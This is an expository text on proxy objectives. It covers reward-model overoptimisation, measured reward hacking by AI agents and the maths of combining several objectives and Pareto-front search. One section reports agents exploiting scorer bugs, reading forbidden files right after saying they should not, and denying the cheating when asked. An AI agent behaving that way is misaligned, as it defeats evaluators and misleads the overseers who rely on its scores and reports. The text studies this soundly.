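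The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and falls to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Distances also can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain.

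Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that bigger agents did more damage, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They liken this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In this case, however, the smaller models learned the gold labels imperfectly, and nobody had left a value out of those labels.

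If developers train a new reward model on fresh labels at the start of each of k equal stages, the formula predicts a final score βd log k higher than that of a single run over the same total distance, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. In the reinforcement learning example, a single run to d ≈ 7.4 ends with no gain, while two stages of half that length end with a gain of about 2.6.

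*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score was linear in √log M, which increases by only about 40% over this 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, √log M fitted barely better than log M, but both fitted far better than √M or M.

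In their theory, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with log M, so a developer who optimises harder without collecting more comparisons risks going past the peak. They tested this by selecting or reweighting answers a model had already written, without training the model on the proxy.

All three studies used a model instead of humans as the judge, so their curves leave out any difference between what the judge rewards and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

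### Agents that pass the test and fail the task

Language models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Evaluators have measured how often these agents reward hack, meaning they get a good score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the evaluator's scoring code.

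The security company Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker tests for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten kinds of task. Most tasks contain a planted clue to material that an honest worker would leave alone, such as another candidate's answer. Three models appear in both sets of results.

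| Model | Frontier Hazard Tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two in both tests, but which of those two cheated more depended on the test. Cheating rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematical research runs and never in five other categories. GPT-6 Sol always cheated in knowledge work and never in software engineering. Cheating at chess fell sharply when one sentence of the prompt was changed to ask for a display of ability against other players instead of a win over the best chess programs. A rate therefore describes an agent only in the situations tested, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that the agent passed up the opportunities to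 cheat that they had planted.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates in cybersecurity tests, where agents must find a hidden string without breaking the rules. All five models cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss cases. It finds no clear trend in cheating with capability and suggests that the details of training matter more. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, report that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability, so neither result settles whether capability itself makes cheating more common.

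These figures show that a high score can be weak evidence that an agent did the task, but not that a missing objective was the cause. Training may have rewarded results and given honest methods no weight, which would be a missing objective, or too little weight. The agent may also have misunderstood the rules, or the test may have had a loophole. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes reward hacking that models learn in training from loopholes in evaluators' tests.

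Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case of cheating. METR's agents disavowed cheating when asked about it. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. But AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and it allows that some had misunderstood.

To show that a missing objective caused an agent to cheat, someone would have to train two versions of the agent that differ only in that objective and compare how often they cheat. Pan and colleagues could trace losses to particular proxies because they wrote both the proxy and the true reward.

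### Signs of an omission

Designers rarely have the true reward to compare with the proxy, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as the proxy rising while an independent check falls. The check has to stay out of the objective, or the optimiser will optimise it too. As his check, Drela calculated drag over the whole range of flight conditions. For programming agents, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model acting as judge and a detector of edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

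A check that rises more slowly than the proxy is weaker evidence than one that falls. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the true score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score, so the proxy exaggerates a real gain.

Estimation errors can cause even a fall. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that a single badly overestimated option can cause a large loss. If the best option is worth 10 and the proxy is exact except that it rates an option worth 3 at 11, the optimiser picks that option and loses 7. Better data would correct this error, but no amount of data on the listed objectives will add a missing one.

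A good early correlation between proxy and true reward is weak evidence that optimising the proxy is safe. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the two usually remained strongly correlated even where optimisation did harm. Some of the drops in true reward were abrupt, so a check made before an increase in capability may give no warning of them. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one of five tasks.

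The other sign is an unmeasured quantity at an extreme value, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts. When Drela minimised drag with no limits on shape, the Daedalus wing section became too thin to exist physically. The program also pushed the pitching moment strongly in one direction, which would have required a heavier wing structure. Designers can use extreme values to find quantities they may have left out, though an extreme value isn't proof of a mistake, since the best design may really have none of something.

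Limiting the quantity at one point may only move the problem elsewhere. For the RAE-2822 airfoil, Drela first fixed the thickness at a single position along the section. Drag fell by 40%, but the program thinned the rest of the region that holds the wing's main structure. Drela then limited structural strain across that whole region instead, and the program made a deep hollow in the underside just in front of the region.

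## Combining several objectives into one number

Even with a complete list of objectives, an engineer has to choose a rule for combining them into one number, called a scalarisation, and set its parameters before an optimiser can pick a design. Drela did this when he averaged drag over several flight speeds. Common scalarisations can lead to very different designs from the same list.

### Weighted sums

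Suppose that higher is better on each of m objectives. The weighted sum gives design x the score

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the design's value on objective i and the weights wᵢ are usually positive numbers that add up to 1. The rule needs only one number per objective, and any ordinary optimiser can maximise the result. If every weight is positive, the best design is always on the Pareto front. The exchange rate is the same everywhere. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, one point on the first objective offsets three points on the second, however low the second has already fallen.

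The main weakness of a weighted sum is that it can miss points on the front whatever the weights are. For example, with weights w and 1 − w, designs A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10) score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The scores of A and C add up to 10, so the higher of them is always at least 5, and no weights select B. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms, calling a point on the front supported if some weights select it and unsupported if none do.

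B would have to be much better to win for even one value of w. At (5.1, 5.1) it would win only for w between 0.49 and 0.51, and at (6, 6) only for w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Das and Dennis (1997) explain the failure geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. On a plot with one score on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards, at the same slope, to the last design it touches. The line through A and C passes through (5, 5), so B lies behind it. Tilting the line so that A falls behind B puts C further ahead of B.

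A straight line can therefore stop only where the front is convex, meaning that it bulges towards the ideal point. The ideal point is an imaginary design with the best attainable value on every objective, here (10, 10). Where the front is concave, meaning that it sags away from the ideal point, the line misses the points in the hollow. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that on a perfectly straight front, one pair of weights makes every point tie. With any other pair, the best point is at one end of the front.

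According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), weights can reach the whole front if the set of options and all the objectives being minimised are convex. Roughly, this means that an equal blend of any two options must also be an option, and must be at least as good on every objective as the average of the two. This is hard to check when the objective values come from a simulation. Miettinen and Hakanen (2017) write in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?* that surprisingly few people who use weighted sums seem to know about the problem.

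A weighted sum can miss some compromises between objectives even in quite simple tasks. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, planned routes for a robot that should take a short path around two obstacles but also keep its distance from them. A weighted sum found many routes through the gap between the obstacles and only a few around the outside, and no choice of weights gave the compromises in between.

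Missing B does harm when the designer needs a single design with neither score too low. It does no harm if the true utility is a weighted sum, because A or C is then better, or if the designer cares only about averages and can toss a coin between A and C.

*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still land in a hollow if the optimiser stops at a local optimum, which beats its neighbours but is not the best overall. The designer can't rely on this, since a better search would move on to an end of the front.

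### The Chebyshev rule

The Chebyshev rule, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, judges each design by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal point z. It selects the design with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(x)).

With both weights set to 1, the calculation for the four designs is as follows.

| Design | Shortfall on first objective | Shortfall on second objective | Larger shortfall |
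|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B (4, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D (3, 3) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The rule selects B. With weights w and 1 − w, it still selects B if w is between 0.375 and 0.625, but selects A if w is higher and C if w is lower. On the plot, points with the same worst shortfall form an L-shaped line, and the corner of the L fits into a hollow that a straight line would pass over. Wilde and colleagues note that for every point on the front, there is a choice of weights that selects it, whatever the front's shape.

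The weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule are the two ends of a family of rules that raise each weighted shortfall to a power p, add the results and take the pth root. With p = 1 the rule selects the same designs as a weighted sum, and as p grows without limit it approaches the Chebyshev rule. With equal weights, B scores 6 × 2^(1/p) while A and C score 10, so the rule selects B once p exceeds about 1.36, which is only a moderate penalty on lopsided designs.

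Some versions measure scores upwards from a worst point. *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* describes one in which the designer maximises the smallest weighted score, minᵢ λᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the score on objective i. With equal weights, this ranks designs by their lowest score. The paper also studies a variant for k objectives that maximises minᵢ (yᵢ/λᵢ)ᵏ. Here the numbers λ give a direction on the plot, and if a ray from the worst point in that direction crosses the front, the rule selects the crossing point. For any set of designs, the highest value of minᵢ (yᵢ/λᵢ)ᵏ in the set, averaged over random directions, is proportional to the set's hypervolume.

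The Chebyshev rule can't separate designs with the same worst shortfall. A design with shortfalls of 4 and 6 dominates B, yet both have a worst shortfall of 6. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple ρ of the sum of the shortfalls to the worst one. With ρ = 0.001, B scores 6.012 and the better design 6.010. The multiple has to stay small because the added term is a weighted sum. In the original example, A and C would again score better than B with any ρ above 2.

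The choice also depends on the ideal point, which can be set by designs that nobody would pick. Suppose a new design scores 16 on the first objective and −10 on the second. The ideal point moves to (16, 10), and the worst shortfalls become 10 for A, 12 for B, 16 for C and 20 for the new design. The rule now selects A instead of B, although neither has changed. In many applications the ideal point isn't known in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, updates an estimate of it during training. In its tests on strongly non-convex fronts, a smoothed Chebyshev rule achieved the most reliable hypervolume of the scalarisations tried.

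Minimising the largest weighted objective can be harder than minimising a weighted sum. In problems with continuous variables, Wilde and colleagues avoid the maximum by minimising a new variable t and requiring every weighted objective to be at most t, which is not fundamentally harder than optimising a weighted sum. The difficulty arises when planning a route on a network of roads or corridors. Suppose a robot can reach a junction at a cost of (2, 2) or (0, 3), and the rest of the route costs (3, 0). At the junction, the first option has the smaller maximum, 2 against 3. But the complete routes cost (5, 2) and (3, 3), so the second option ends with the smaller maximum, 3 against 5. A planner minimising the maximum therefore can't keep only the best-looking way to reach each junction, as it could with a weighted sum. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm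 solves every large case quickly, though their own search ran in practical time in simulations.

The extra reach is useful only if there is a trade-off to explore. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applies the Chebyshev rule to harnesses, the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. On one benchmark, only two harnesses were on the front in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. The rule still helped direct the search by rejecting new versions that improved one objective by sacrificing the other.

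### Limits and priorities

A designer can also optimise one objective and set a minimum for each of the others:

maximise f₁(x), subject to fⱼ(x) ≥ εⱼ for every other objective j.

Engineers call this the ε-constraint method. Suppose the designer maximises the first score and sets a minimum for the second.

| Minimum second score | Design selected | Its first score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 |
| 3 | B | 4 |
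| 4 | B | 4 |
| 5 | C | 0 |
| 11 | none | – |

The method can reach any point on the front, including points in hollow sections. Its limits are in the objectives' own units, so an engineer can cap noise at 40 decibels without having to decide how much a decibel matters relative to the other objectives. For these reasons the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* strongly favours it over the weighted sum, and adds that it isn't much harder to use.

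Its drawback is that a small change in a limit can greatly change the result. Raising the minimum on the second score from 4 to 4.1 moves the choice from B to C and cuts the first score from 4 to 0. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that a promising design that narrowly misses a limit will never be found. Once a design meets the limit, further gains on that objective are ignored, so with a minimum of 4, a design scoring (4.1, 4) beats one scoring (4, 9). Designs that tie on the main objective need a further check, since one may dominate another. The designer also has to choose which objective to optimise and find limits that some design can meet.

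Strict priority, or lexicographic order, requires only a ranking of the objectives. The optimiser first finds the best attainable value of the most important objective. Among the designs that reach that value, it then finds the best value of the next objective, and so on. The designer needs no exchange rates, and the units don't matter. This suits cases where one objective comes before everything else, as when a firm will not accept any avoidable risk to its workers for the sake of profit.

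Taken literally, the rule uses the second objective only when designs tie on the first, which is rare when the objectives are continuous measurements. The firm would have to give up any amount of profit for the smallest measurable gain in safety. With designs A, B and C, the rule selects A if the first objective has priority and C if the second does. It can't select B, because it ranks whole-number scores from 0 to 10 in the same order as a weighted sum with weights of 11 and 1. A common fix is to allow some slack on the first objective. If designs within 6 points of the best first score are all compared on the second objective, A and B both qualify and B wins. This is the constraint method with the limit set relative to the best attainable value.

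### Achievement functions

An achievement function starts from a target for each objective, called a reference point r, and selects the design with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − fᵢ(x)) + ρ Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − fᵢ(x)).

The formula is the Chebyshev rule with its tie-break, except that the designer's target replaces the ideal point. The weights usually only put the objectives on a common scale, and the designer expresses preferences by moving the target. With both weights at 1 and ρ close to zero, the worst shortfalls are as follows.

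| Target | A | B | C | Design selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
| (9, 1) | 1 | 5 | 9 | A |
| (0, 12) | 12 | 8 | 2 | C |
| (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 | B |

A negative number means the design beats the target on both objectives. D, at (3, 3), also beats the target of (2, 2), but the rule selects B instead. The rule returns a design on the front even if the target is too easy or impossible to meet, whereas the constraint method would return nothing if given a minimum of 10 on both objectives.

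Miettinen and Hakanen recommend using achievement functions in a loop. The designer sets a target, looks at the resulting design and a few close alternatives, and then revises the target. The designer learns what is possible along the way and doesn't have to know all their preferences at the start. In some versions, the designer instead specifies which objectives should improve, which are satisfactory and which may get worse. This takes a person's time. If nobody can revise the target, an overambitious one may lead to a design far from what the designer hoped for, and the scaling of the objectives still affects which design counts as closest to the target.

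### Two fronts with known shapes

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested several rules on two fronts given by exact formulas, so that no flaw in the search could affect the result. Both criteria run from 0 to 1, and lower is better:

- Convex front: c₂ = (4/3) × [1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4]
- Concave front: c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁²

For each rule, Frommann varied the preference setting from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and recorded which of 10,001 points on the front came out best. On the concave front, the weighted sum selected only the two end points. This is because the balanced point, at about (0.56, 0.56), scores 0.56 with equal weights, which is worse than the 0.5 at each end. As the weight on c₁ passes 0.5, the choice jumps from one end to the other. The achievement function, with the ideal point as its target, selected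 points along almost the entire front.

Each point on the convex front is optimal for some weights, but the points selected by the weighted sum still clustered near the ends because of the front's slope. Any weight on c₁ below 0.25 selects one end and any weight above about 0.73 selects the other, so roughly half of the possible weights give no compromise. An engineer who tries a few weights and keeps getting the same extreme design therefore can't conclude that the front is concave or that there are no compromises.

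*SURF* (2026) found the same contrast on two other concave fronts. With sixteen evenly spaced weights, a weighted sum produced only two distinct points, while the Chebyshev rule produced sixteen. Those sixteen points were unevenly spaced, but adjusting the weights step by step removed nearly all of the unevenness.

Frommann also tested a desirability function, which turns each criterion into a mark between 0 and 1 and multiplies the marks:

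D = (1 − c₁²)^α × (1 − c₂²)^(1−α).

At either end of the front, one criterion has its worst value and a mark of 0, so D is also 0. The rule therefore avoids the ends and favours balanced designs on both fronts. This is useful if a complete failure on one criterion would make a design worthless, but a designer who wanted an extreme design could not get one with this rule.

The last method used fuzzy logic, which combines verbal rules about how acceptable each criterion is. When one rule rated designs close to a chosen compromise on both criteria as "tolerable", the method always selected the same end of the concave front. Changing that rating to "desirable" spread the choices almost evenly along the front. The effect of verbal rules can be as hard to predict as that of weights, even though the rules may look easier to understand. Frommann concludes that no rule is best in general and that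 the choice of rule is part of the preference.

### Why weights depend on units

Suppose an engineer wants to minimise delay plus cost. Design P has a delay of 0.2 seconds and a cost of 5, and design Q has a delay of 0.4 seconds and a cost of 3.

| Unit of delay | P | Q | Design selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 | 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 | Q |
| Milliseconds | 200 + 5 = 205 | 400 + 3 = 403 | P |

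The designs are the same in both rows. An unweighted sum in seconds treats one second of delay as worth one unit of cost, and a sum in milliseconds treats it as worth 1,000. P saves 0.2 seconds for 2 extra units of cost, so it is the better choice only if a second is worth more than 10 units. When nobody knows the weights and the designer uses x + y, as in Neth's example of a proxy with the wrong weights, the choice of units determines how much one objective counts against the other.

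The Chebyshev rule's choice also depends on the units. P falls short of the ideal point (0.2 seconds and a cost of 3) by 2 units of cost, and Q by 0.2 seconds, or 200 milliseconds. The rule therefore picks Q when time is measured in seconds and P when it is measured in milliseconds, so its choice flips as it does for the sum. Changing the units doesn't affect limits or strict priorities, because 0.3 seconds and 300 milliseconds are the same limit.

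Normalisation removes the units. For an objective to be minimised, the usual formula is

(value − ideal value) ÷ (nadir value − ideal value),

where the nadir value is the worst that the objective takes on the Pareto front. Each objective then runs from 0 at best to 1 at worst. With only P and Q available, P scores 0 for delay and 1 for cost, Q scores the reverse, and equal weights give a tie. A third design settles the matter, and which way it does so depends on the design.

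| Third design | Range of delay | Range of cost | Total for P | Total for Q | Design selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, cost 2 | 1.0 s | 3 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Q |
| 0.1 seconds, cost 13 | 0.3 s | 10 | 0.53 | 1.00 | P |

The third design scores 1.00 in each case, so it never wins, but it changes the ranges and therefore how much one second is implicitly worth, which is 3 units of cost in the first row and about 33 in the second. Equal weights after normalisation mean that the full range of one objective is worth as much as the full range of the other, which there is rarely a reason to believe. The nadir values are also hard to find in practice, and Miettinen and Hakanen warn that the common way of estimating them may be unreliable.

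In swing weighting, the designer deals with this by comparing the ranges directly. The designer imagines a design with the worst value on every objective and decides which single improvement, from worst to best, would be most valuable. That swing gets 100 points, and the designer rates the others against it. Suppose that for P and Q, cutting the cost from 5 to 3 gets 100 points and cutting the delay from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds gets 40. Dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.71 for cost and 0.29 for delay. P, with the worst cost and the best delay, scores 0.71, and Q scores 0.29. Lower is better, so the designer should choose Q. These ratings treat a second of delay as equivalent to 4 units of cost, and P becomes the better choice only when a second is equivalent to more than 10.

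If the engineer adds the design with a delay of 1.2 seconds and a cost of 2 to the list, the ranges widen and the weights have to be set again. At the same price per second, the cost swing of 3 units is now worth 150 points and the delay swing of one second is worth 200. Delay now has the larger weight, 0.57 against 0.43, although the engineer's preferences haven't changed and the choice is still Q. A statement such as "cost matters twice as much as delay" therefore has no clear meaning until someone says how much cost and how much delay. The method assumes that each further tenth of a second matters equally, and it relies on people answering hypothetical questions consistently.

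Another problem is that adding overlapping objectives can reduce the influence of the most important one, even if it still ranks first. Miettinen and Hakanen cite an example of choosing a spouse from three candidates on five criteria, in which the candidate with the highest weighted score is the worst on the most heavily weighted criterion. This can happen when the other criteria are related. Suppose one criterion has a weight of 0.4 and four others, which tend to rise and fall together, have 0.15 each. A candidate with 10 on the first and 0 on the rest scores 4, while a candidate with 0 on the first and 10 on the rest scores 6, because the four related criteria act as one with a weight of 0.6.

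### The cost of wrong exchange rates

The best option under a tradeoff proxy is always on the Pareto front, so how far true utility can fall depends on the worst part of the front. Cross and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 6.1. Suppose that the attainable combinations of attributes are bounded, and let η be any level of true utility below the best attainable. Then fully optimising some tradeoff proxy brings true utility to η or below if and only if some point on the front has a true utility of η or less.

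If every point on the front is worth more than η, the result of the optimisation is too, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any point on the front and construct a proxy that has its only maximum there. The region of points that would dominate the chosen point contains no attainable points, so they can draw a contour that stays close to the region's edge and touches the attainable set only at the chosen point. The contour looks much like the L of the Chebyshev rule, opened slightly so that the proxy still rises with every attribute.

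The theorem explains how the automated restaurant can end up ignoring customer satisfaction. The budget for ingredients is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every point on the curved edge of the attainable region is on the front, including the one with the most meals and no satisfaction, so some proxy that values both attributes has its maximum there. Measuring both attributes accurately doesn't help, because the proxy's only error is in how it weights them against each other.

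The theorem allows proxies of any shape, and a weighted sum with wrong weights can do less damage. If the true utility of the four designs is the unweighted sum of their scores, the worst point on the front is B, with a utility of 8. No weighted sum selects B, and those with positive weights all select A or C, which both have the maximum utility of 10. A Chebyshev proxy can reach more of the front, including more of its bad points, and with equal weights it selects B.

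In extreme cases, a tradeoff proxy can select the worst attainable state. If the true utility is 3a + b, designs A, B, C and D are worth 30, 16, 10 and 12, and the proxy a + 3b selects C, the worst of the four. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an attainable state that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other, and they regard such cases as possible but not very natural. Usually it is possible to do worse on every attribute at once, for instance by wasting resources, so the front lies above the worst states.

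The true utility lost by using a wrong rate depends on the shape of the front. In the earlier example, the true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, with neither attribute below 0.

- If the limit is a + b ≤ 1, the proxy is highest at (0, 1), where true utility is 1. The best attainable is 2, at (1, 0), so the loss is 50%.
- If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1, a quarter disc, the proxy is highest at about (0.45, 0.89), where true utility is about 1.79. The best attainable is about 2.24, so the loss is 20%.

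Other proxies for the same true utility show how the loss grows with the error.

| Proxy | Loss with a straight front | Loss with a round front |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + 1.5b | 0% | 1.6% |
| a + b | 0% to 50% (all points tie) | 5.1% |
| a + 1.1b | 50% | 6.7% |
| a + 2b | 50% | 20% |
| a + 10b | 50% | 47% |

On the straight front, even large errors in the weights lose no utility until b's weight exceeds a's and the system jumps to the other end. On the round front, every error loses some utility, but small errors lose very little. The share lost is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and proxy weight vectors. A designer who knows that the front is round can therefore accept rough weights. If the front is straight or hollow, it is worth checking how close the weights are to the point where the choice jumps.

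As with the spiked proxy, the theorem shows that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Estimating their likelihood would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a distribution that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them too. However, the probability this distribution gives to any one function depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

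Without such probabilities, a designer can still limit the damage by combining weights with minimum levels. If the designer requires at least 0.25 of each attribute on the straight front, the proxy a + 2b leads to (0.25, 0.75) instead of (0, 1), and the loss falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the designer had used the right weights, the same requirement would stop the system at (0.75, 0.25), a loss of 12.5%. Whether the minimum levels are worthwhile therefore depends on how far the designer trusts the weights.

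## Computing the set of best trade-offs, and what each added objective costs

A designer who sets weights, limits or targets in advance must state a preference before seeing what is attainable. The alternative is to compute the Pareto front, or a good sample of it, and choose afterwards. A wrong exchange rate between objectives can't skew this kind of search, and the person choosing can compare actual designs. But the search is much larger, and it grows with every added objective.

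One way to sample the front is to run a scalarisation many times with different weights. Evolutionary algorithms can sample it in a single run. They maintain a population of solutions, create random variants of them and keep the most useful results.

### NSGA-II step by step

Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2002. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, count more than 50,000 citations and call it by far the dominant algorithm in practice. It works as follows:

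1. Create N random solutions.
2. Make N new solutions by combining members of the population and changing them slightly at random.
3. Pool the old and new solutions and sort them into layers. The first layer contains every solution that nothing in the pool dominates. The second contains every solution that nothing dominates once the first layer is set aside, and so on.
4. Fill the next population one layer at a time, until a layer doesn't fit.
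5. From that layer, keep the solutions with the largest crowding distance, breaking ties at random.
6. Return to step 2.

The crowding distance measures how much room a solution has around it. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer by that objective, takes the gap between the solution's two neighbours and divides it by the layer's range. The crowding distance is the sum of these results. Solutions at either end of a sorted list get an infinite distance, so the algorithm keeps them.

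Suppose N is 3 and the pool contains designs A to D, plus E at (9, 1) and F at (2, 2).

| Design | Scores | Layer | Crowding distance | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 | infinite | yes |
| B | (4, 4) | 1 | 1.8 | yes |
| C | (0, 10) | 1 | infinite | yes |
| E | (9, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | no |
| D | (3, 3) | 2 | – | no |
| F | (2, 2) | 3 | – | no |

The first layer has four members, but only three places are available. B's neighbours are C and E, so its distance is 9/10 + 9/10 = 1.8. E sits between A and B, so its distance is 6/10 + 4/10 = 1, and it drops out. B survives even though no weighted sum can select it, because dominance does not depend on whether the front is convex or concave.

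A search that favours gaps can keep returning to one that cannot be filled, such as a gap where a constraint rules out every design. Antkiewicz and Myszkowski (2024), in *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)*, count how often the search has tried each region and lower the region's priority as that count rises. They report better results than existing methods on two constrained problems, including project scheduling with up to five objectives.

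### Decomposition and hypervolume methods

MOEA/D divides the task into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights, and assigns one member of the population to each problem. Under the Chebyshev rule, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the first objective, the best of the original four designs are C, B and A respectively. Problems with similar weights tend to have similar solutions, so the algorithm makes new solutions from those of neighbouring problems. A good new solution can replace the current one in several of these problems.

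SMS-EMOA sorts solutions into layers as NSGA-II does, but uses hypervolume instead of crowding distance. When it has to remove a solution, it removes the one whose loss reduces the hypervolume least. With the reference point at (−1, −1), A alone accounts for an area of 1, E for 5, C for 6 and B for 12, so SMS-EMOA would remove A and keep E, the opposite of NSGA-II's choice. With the reference point at (−10, −10), A's area rises to 10 while E's stays at 5, so SMS-EMOA would remove E instead.

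Hypervolume is also slow to compute. According to *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024), the time to compute crowding distances for N solutions and m objectives grows as mN log N. The best known method for computing hypervolume contributions takes time of the order of N^(m/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 solutions, N^(m/3) is 10,000 for four objectives, a million for six and a billion for nine.

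Allmendinger and colleagues found the same exponential growth in measured running times on sets of 1,000 points, so it isn't limited to rare worst cases. A program can instead estimate the hypervolume by drawing random points and counting how many the set dominates. In their comparison, estimating was slower than exact computation with four objectives, about as fast with six and clearly faster with eight or ten. The result depends on the precision required, because an estimate five times as precise takes about 25 times as long.

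### How dominance weakens

If two random options are compared on m objectives without ties, and each objective is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, the first option has a (1/2)^m chance of winning on every objective. The second has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^m, or 1/2^(m−1).

Adding objectives lowers the chance of dominance and increases the number of weight settings. If an engineer divides the total weight into ten equal parts and tries every way of sharing them among m objectives, there are (m + 9)! ÷ (10! × (m − 1)!) weight vectors to try.

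| Objectives | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Weight vectors with 10 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 1,001 |
| 7 | 1 in 64 | 8,008 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 20,030,010 |

Even the large grids are coarse. With ten objectives, only one of the 92,378 vectors gives every objective some weight, a tenth each. Allmendinger and colleagues tested the smallest grids that have at least 100 vectors. For ten objectives, that grid has three divisions and 220 vectors, each of which gives zero weight to at least seven objectives. They also found that neighbouring vectors lie further apart as objectives are added, so MOEA/D benefits less from sharing between neighbours.

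They measured the effect on dominance with artificial problems called NK landscapes. Each solution was a string of ten bits, so a computer could check all 1,024 of them. For every objective, each bit contributed a random amount that depended on whether it was 0 or 1, and the score was the average of the ten contributions. They generated 30 such problems and varied the number of objectives from 2 to 20. Fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and over 99% with 20.

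These problems are tiny, and their objectives are nearly independent. One option dominates another more often when objectives rise and fall together, and less often when they conflict. The percentages therefore don't carry over to an engineering problem with the same number of objectives, though the direction of the change usually does. If no two designs tie on any objective, adding an objective can never remove a design from the front, because a rival would have to beat it on one more score, but it can easily add designs. For example, if D scores 5 on a new third objective and B scores 2, B no longer dominates D.

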